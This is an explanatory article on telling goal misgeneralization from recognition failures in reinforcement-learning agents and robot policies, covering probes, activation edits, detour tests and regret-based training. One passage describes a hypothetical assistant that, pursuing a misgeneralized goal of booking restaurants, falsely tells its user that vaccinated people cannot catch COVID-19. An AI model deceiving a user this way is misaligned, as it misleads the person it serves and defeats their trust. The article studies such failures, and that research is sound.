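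The agents trained on 50 levels and were tested on new ones with more or less lava. For one type of agent, about 3 percent of imagined targets could never occur in the game and about 5 percent were impossible from the agent's current state. With the added component, the agent chose impossible targets less often and did better on the new levels.

Zhao and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a "delusional behavior" in which an agent competently pursues a problematic target. In the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao argues that judging targets better reduces both kinds of failure. Better judgement is a gain in capability because an agent needs to understand its own abilities to know whether it can reach a target. Zhao also counts it as a reduction in goal misgeneralization because it makes the agent less likely to choose a bad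 target.

This is an argument, not a measured result, because the experiments counted impossible targets and completed levels without sorting failures into the two categories. It does show how one mistake can fit both labels. The agent's final aim is still to defeat the monster, but a false belief about what it can reach leads it to choose a bad intermediate target. An observer might see only an agent heading for the wrong place.

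The added component could help only a CoinRun agent whose target is impossible, such as touching a coin at the end wall when the coin is somewhere else. It would not correct an agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level, because the agent can get there.

### Repair and danger

The classification matters most for deciding how to correct an agent. An agent whose goal is to reach the coin needs only a better coin detector, while one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level needs to be trained to pursue a different goal.

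Varied training can help in both cases, but whether other remedies work depends on the cause. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person when they disagree. This should work if some of the models pursue the coin and others pursue the end of the level. If none of them can detect displaced coins, they will all run right, and the person won't be asked.

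A wrong goal and a lost capability also pose different dangers. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life, usually by booking restaurants. During the pandemic, the user asks for a video call. The assistant knows that she prefers this, but its goal is to book restaurants, so it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An assistant that had only failed to recognize the pandemic might suggest a restaurant once, but it would have no reason to deceive her after she asked for a call.

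Recognition failures can still be deadly. Armstrong and colleagues give a self-driving car that runs over a jaywalking pedestrian as an example of goal misgeneralization, citing a news report about a recognition failure in an Uber car that hit and killed a woman. An obvious fix for such a car is to make it better at recognizing pedestrians. The restaurant-booking assistant would not benefit from a similar fix, because it already identifies its user's wishes correctly.

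## Which tests separate an unseen object from an unwanted one?

An agent that cannot recognize an object can take the same path as one that recognizes it but heads elsewhere, so an experimenter needs more than observation to tell them apart. Tests can change the agent's inputs, examine or alter its internal activity, or retrain part of its network. In most of these tests, a positive result is informative but a negative one is ambiguous.

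### Checking what enters the network

The easiest test is to draw the same scene with and without the object and compare the exact numbers that enter the network, after any cropping or shrinking. If the two sets are identical, no network could have detected the object from that input. This check would have exposed the disappearing lines in the maze experiment before anyone trained an agent.

A non-zero difference shows only that the object was available to the network. The difference may be a single faint pixel, or a colour that the network has learned to ignore. If the agent has memory, the experimenter must check every frame, because an object seen earlier could still influence the agent's actions.

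The same check applies to instructions. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies for simulated robot arms on requests that differed from those in their training. It excluded one policy from its conclusions about following instructions because that policy receives the name of a task instead of the written instruction.

### Hiding the object

The experimenter can run an invisible-object control, which compares the agent's behavior on matched levels with the object visible and invisible. If the behavior differs between the two versions by more than it varies between identical runs, the network registered something. If the behavior is the same, the agent may have missed the object or ignored it, which is why the invisible-coin results in CoinRun were inconclusive.

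A difference in behavior can also mislead, because an agent might swerve around a yellow disc as an unfamiliar obstacle without recognizing it as a coin. Replacing the coin with an unfamiliar object of similar size and brightness would show whether the reaction is specific to coins.

Changing the context as well as the object can reveal more. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this with the critic of an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe in game states and left everything else unchanged. The critic gave its highest estimate to the combination of diamond and pickaxe in 95.61 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected if it had ranked the four combinations at random.

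Having more items usually lowered the critic's estimates, because a full inventory means the agent has already earned most of the available rewards. Swapping in a late-game inventory lowered the estimate for both early and late scenes in 89.1 percent of the pairs tested. The combination therefore seems to rank highest because the pickaxe makes the diamond collectable, not because the critic simply adds a bonus for each item.

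If the researchers had tested only agents without a pickaxe, they might have found little response to diamonds and concluded that the critic could not detect them. An object can affect behaviour in some situations and not in others. For a coin, the obvious test is to compare hiding it beside the end wall with hiding it halfway along the level.

### Removing the competition

An agent that wants both the coin and the end of the level may always choose the end. Removing the proxy goal can reveal the weaker attraction. In a maze with two objects, the experimenter can easily do this by leaving only the other object. If the agent then reaches that object more often than it would reach an invisible one by accident, it detects the object and has some tendency to approach it.

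If the agent wanders instead, it may not see the object, or it may not want it. It may also never have learned how to approach the object from its current position, like the CoinRun agent that jumped against the end wall with the coin behind it.

Some proxies are also hard to remove. Because "keep heading right" is a direction, an agent that learned this rule can follow it wherever the experimenter puts the wall. It would pass a lone coin just as it passed one in an ordinary level.

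### Making the agent pay a detour

Researchers studying what agents come to value have proposed a more demanding version of the test. The experimenter places several objects that accompanied reward in training so that going to one takes the agent off its route to another, then moves one closer to see whether the agent changes course for it. An agent that repeatedly takes a longer route to reach an object must detect the object and give it some weight.

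The length of the detour can also measure that weight. Suppose each step costs the agent k points and the cheese is worth c points to it. If the cheese lies d steps off the route, going there and back takes 2d steps, so the agent should turn aside when

c > 2dk

With c = 0.2 and k = 0.01, the agent should detour for cheese up to nine steps away and be indifferent at ten. An agent that values cheese less will stop detouring at a shorter distance.

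Poor detection could produce the same pattern, because cheese that is further away may be harder for the network to detect. The experimenter can separate the two explanations by moving a wall so the path gets longer while the cheese stays at the same point in the image. If the agent now goes past the cheese, path length probably mattered. Moving the cheese in the image while keeping the path equally long tests detection. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied may have been sensitive to both path length and the cheese's position in the image.

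The proposal reasonably assumes that an agent will never take a detour for something it has not come to value. But an agent also won't take a detour for something it cannot see, so if it takes no detour, an observer can't tell whether it failed to see the object or doesn't value it.

### Same scene, different request

Robots that take instructions allow a stronger behavioural test, because the experimenter can change the goal without changing the scene. Li and colleagues repeated each starting position several times and asked for a different object each time. A policy passed only if it followed every request from that position, which an agent that pursues the same object regardless of the request cannot do.

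The chance level depends on the number of objects. With k objects and a random choice each time, the probability of following all k requests is

(1/k)^k

This is 25 percent for two objects and about 4 percent for three. Across the ten scenes, it averages 16 percent.

| Tested system | Followed every request | Moved the same object every time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten robot policies, 1,000 starting positions | 3.9% | 68% |
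| Random chooser | 16% | 33% |
| GPT-6 agent, 50 starting positions | 88% | 2% |

The policies did worse than chance because they had strong favourites. The GPT-6 agent shows that the requests were possible to follow.

Li and colleagues then ruled out other explanations. To see whether the new scenes were the problem, they repeated the test on the original training tasks. Five of the six policies they checked never moved the blue block first in 100 runs with that instruction. Missing skills could not explain the result either, since nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of the ten related training tasks in 70 percent or more of episodes. In three training tasks, the favoured object was the one handled first in the demonstrations.

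In another test, a separate vision-language agent chose the object while one of the policies carried out the movement. On its own, that policy had never followed every request in three of the scenes. When the agent chose the object, the policy followed every request from 7, 6 and 3 of 10 starting positions in those scenes. Much of the failure therefore came from how the policy selected the object.

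To select the requested object, a policy must both identify it and act on the request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong choice doesn't show whether the policy misperceived the objects or disregarded the instruction, and even this careful series of controls doesn't settle which happened. Two policies reportedly trained on the same demonstrations did follow colour requests, so the camera images contained enough information to tell the blocks apart, but the other eight networks may not have extracted it.

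How a choice is measured also matters. A gripper can brush one object on its way to another, so the researchers counted an object as chosen only once it had moved at least 5 centimetres. Counting first touches would record some accidental contacts as wrong choices.

### Reading the object's position

An experimenter can use a probe to check whether the network represents the object, even when behaviour gives no sign of it. The experimenter moves the object to many positions, records the network's activity each time, and trains the probe to predict the position from that activity. The experimenter must then test the probe on positions or scenes that were not used in training.

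*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies MolmoBot, a robot policy that runs in simulated houses. The researchers moved the target object across the work surface and trained a linear probe to predict its coordinates. In houses held back from training, the probe accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the object's position, with an error smaller than the width of the gripper.

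When an agent passes a displaced coin, the experimenter should train two probes on its network. The first is trained only on coins beside the end wall and tested on coins elsewhere. If it succeeds, the network represents coins in much the same way in both places. The second is trained directly on displaced coins. If only the second succeeds, the network contains some information about displaced coins but represents them differently from familiar ones, as one would expect if the agent recognizes coins only in their usual place.

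The first layers of a network retain most of the image, so a probe there may find the coin by itself, much as it could from the raw pixels. To control for this, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same kind of probe on the agent's raw observation. A probe's success suggests that the network has done some of the processing needed to locate the coin only if the probe outperforms that baseline.

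A decoded map can also help explain mistakes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids given as text. Their probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the decoded map were correct.

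An agent with a blurred map and the right goal would make mistakes like these. But the agent has only four possible moves, so some bad moves must fit the decoded map by chance. The true grid also matched the model's choices slightly better than the decoded map did over all moves (about 87 percent against 82.5 percent). Testing the moves against maps decoded from other runs would show how much of the 57.9 percent is coincidence.

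### Why readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. Suppose a probe reads the coin's position along a direction v in the network's activity a, while the actor's next step depends on a different direction w. If the coin changes the activity by an amount δ along v, the input to the actor changes by

δ (w · v)

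When the two directions are at right angles, w · v is zero, so the probe could read the coin perfectly even if the coin had no effect on the action through this route.

Robot policies may retain information in this way from earlier training on words and images. Jiang and colleagues could read the requested object's name from the internal activity of policies that reached for a different object. By one attention-based measure, the instruction supplied 25.6 to 27.9 percent of the input to π0.5's actions in LIBERO, but only about 1.7 percent in another set of simulated tasks. They also found that before training on robot tasks, similar activity usually meant the same requested object, but after it, similar activity in the middle layers more often meant the same scene.

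### Changing the activity

An experimenter can test whether the agent uses the information by changing it and watching what the agent does. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Their agent's network has three layers, each with an 8 by 8 grid of activity that corresponds to the board. The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never".

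Each probe learns a vector w for each answer. To make the network represent that answer at a given square, the researchers added the vector to the activity g there:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with both kinds of route for a box. Normally the agent takes the short route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added the direction that leads onto the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

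| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random changes sometimes worked too. The gap between the columns is good evidence that the agent's actions depend on these representations, but the representations are of planned moves, not the positions of objects. The closest experiment on an object is the cheese-channel intervention by Mini and colleagues, which redirected a mouse.

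An experimenter could apply the same method to the displaced coin by recording the activity that a coin produces beside the end wall and inserting it at the displaced coin's position. If the agent turns toward the coin, it was ready to pursue coins but had failed to recognize this one. If it runs past, either it does not pursue coins or the inserted activity did not reach the relevant layers. Inserting the same activity beside the end wall, where the agent's normal response is known, would help check whether the activity reaches those layers. The recorded activity may also represent part of the wall, so the experimenter should insert activity from a bare wall as a control.

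Intervention experiments can mislead. Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's position from a single layer of their language model, but to change the model's moves they had to change every layer at once at particular points in the text. Changing one layer at those points did not change the moves. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the network holds the information in several places.

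An agent may also react without changing its target. Li and colleagues replaced part of one policy's activity with activity from a run in which a different object was requested. The planned arm movements changed, but shifted towards the other object by an average of only 0.56 millimetres, with a margin of error that included zero. Almost any disturbance can alter an agent's movements, so the experimenter has to measure where the agent goes.

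Behaviour may even move in the opposite direction to the edit. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, researchers changed the MolmoBot network's estimate of its own wrist angle, and the robot turned its wrist the other way, as if to correct an error. When they maintained the change at every step, the wrist turned back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the angle of the edit. The paper concludes that this edit changed the policy's estimate of its state, whereas an edit to the gripper signal changed the command itself. Similarly, an edit that makes a game agent place itself too far to the right could send it left, and someone expecting it to go right would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

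### Retraining one part at a time

A proposed retraining experiment could also help locate the fault. The experimenter would make two copies of the agent and train both on levels with displaced coins, updating only the later layers in one copy and only the early layers in the other. The experimenter would then compare how much training each copy needs before it reliably collects the coin.

If the original agent detected coins but ignored them, the later layers should learn quickly when trained alone, because the signal they need already exists. If the early layers discard information about the coin, the later layers can't recover it, and their training should stall. An agent that barely responds to coins might produce a result between these two.

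The reverse test, retraining only the early layers, is harder to interpret because success does not prove that those layers were at fault. They might learn to respond to a displaced coin as they do to the end wall. The unchanged later layers would then steer the agent to the coin, even though the agent could already detect coins before the retraining.

As with the repaired CoinRun agent, learning speed should be compared with the speed for an object the agent has never encountered. If the later layers learned to collect coins in 100,000 steps but needed 2 million to collect an equally conspicuous purple gem, that would suggest the early layers already distinguished coins from other objects. If both took 2 million steps, earlier experience with coins did not speed up learning. The result may depend on where the experimenter divides the network, so several division points are worth trying.

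This comparison is meant to find which part of the network has to change, whereas quick retraining of the whole network is used to decide whether an agent counts as capable.

### A cure that works for either fault

Retraining the whole agent on more varied levels often solves the practical problem without revealing its cause. For example, the minimax-regret training studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues automatically searches for levels on which the agent does badly.

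Regret is the gap between the best possible average reward on a level and what the agent gets. For a policy π on a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = best possible reward(θ) − reward(π, θ)

A mouse that always runs to the corner gets the full reward of 1 when the cheese is there, so its regret is 0. If the cheese is somewhere else it can reach, the mouse may get 0, which makes its regret 1. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy could earn any reward, so the regret is 0. A program that selects levels for low reward could therefore waste training on impossible ones, but a program that selects for high regret would not favor them.

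In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent has the highest regret, and the agent learns to minimize this worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average reward within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. When the agent observes the whole level, this follows because a perfect policy has no regret on any level. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level.

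Actual training only approximates this. The researchers tested it in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, so going to the dish became a proxy goal. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests, and training levels had many chests and few keys. A mouse that had learned to gather keys would waste time when keys were plentiful and chests were scarce.

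The researchers varied the share of training levels on which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior. To succeed, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10 percent in the corner and key worlds, and about 1 percent in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less. When the researchers gave exact regret values to the most capable method, which edits levels to make similar ones, it succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000.

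Exact regret values are rarely available. When the same method estimated regret from the best score reached so far on each level, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world. Methods that only replay levels can't help if the revealing levels never occur, but moving the cheese in existing levels can create them.

These results don't show whether the mouse couldn't detect cheese away from the corner or detected it and preferred the corner. Both faults cause high regret on the same levels, so the adversary chooses those levels in either case. The agent then gains reward by learning whichever it lacks, to detect the cheese or to pursue it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped the trained agents' success by the position of the cheese and found that better training enlarged the area of success, but learning either one would produce such a map.

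Training would fix any failure to detect the cheese unless the fault was in the input. If shrinking an image erases the cheese, no amount of training will let the network detect it. The agent in these experiments received each maze as a grid of true-or-false values, so the cheese was not lost this way.

To learn the cause, an experimenter has to test a copy of the agent saved before the repair. Testing copies saved during training would also show whether the network starts detecting the object before the agent starts pursuing it. Bush and colleagues used this approach with their Sokoban agent, saving a copy every million steps for the first 50 million. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became readable.

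The Crafter agent collected a diamond in only 35 percent of episodes, even though its critic responded to collectable diamonds. In 69 percent of episodes it walked into lava, which ended the game without a penalty. When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, it did not walk into lava and collected diamonds much more often. This improvement alone doesn't rule out that the new agent had learned to recognize diamonds. The tests on the original critic make it more likely that the incentives were at fault, although they don't show what the actor registered.

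### Predictions for four agents

The table assumes that the object appears in the network's input, that it is in an unfamiliar place, and that the proxy goal is still available. The last agent in the table pursues the object whenever the agent recognizes it. The "usual signal" is the network activity that the object produces in its usual place, and the probe was trained only on objects in that place.

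| Agent | Hiding the object changes its path | It takes a detour for the object | The probe finds the object | Inserting the usual signal redirects it | Retraining only the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees and pursues the object | Yes | Yes, if short enough | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Sees and ignores it | No | No | Yes | No | Works quickly |
| Does not see it | No | No | No | No signal to insert | Slow or unsuccessful |
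| Recognizes it only in its usual place | No | No | Poorly or not at all | Yes | Slow, unless the early layers keep some trace of the object |
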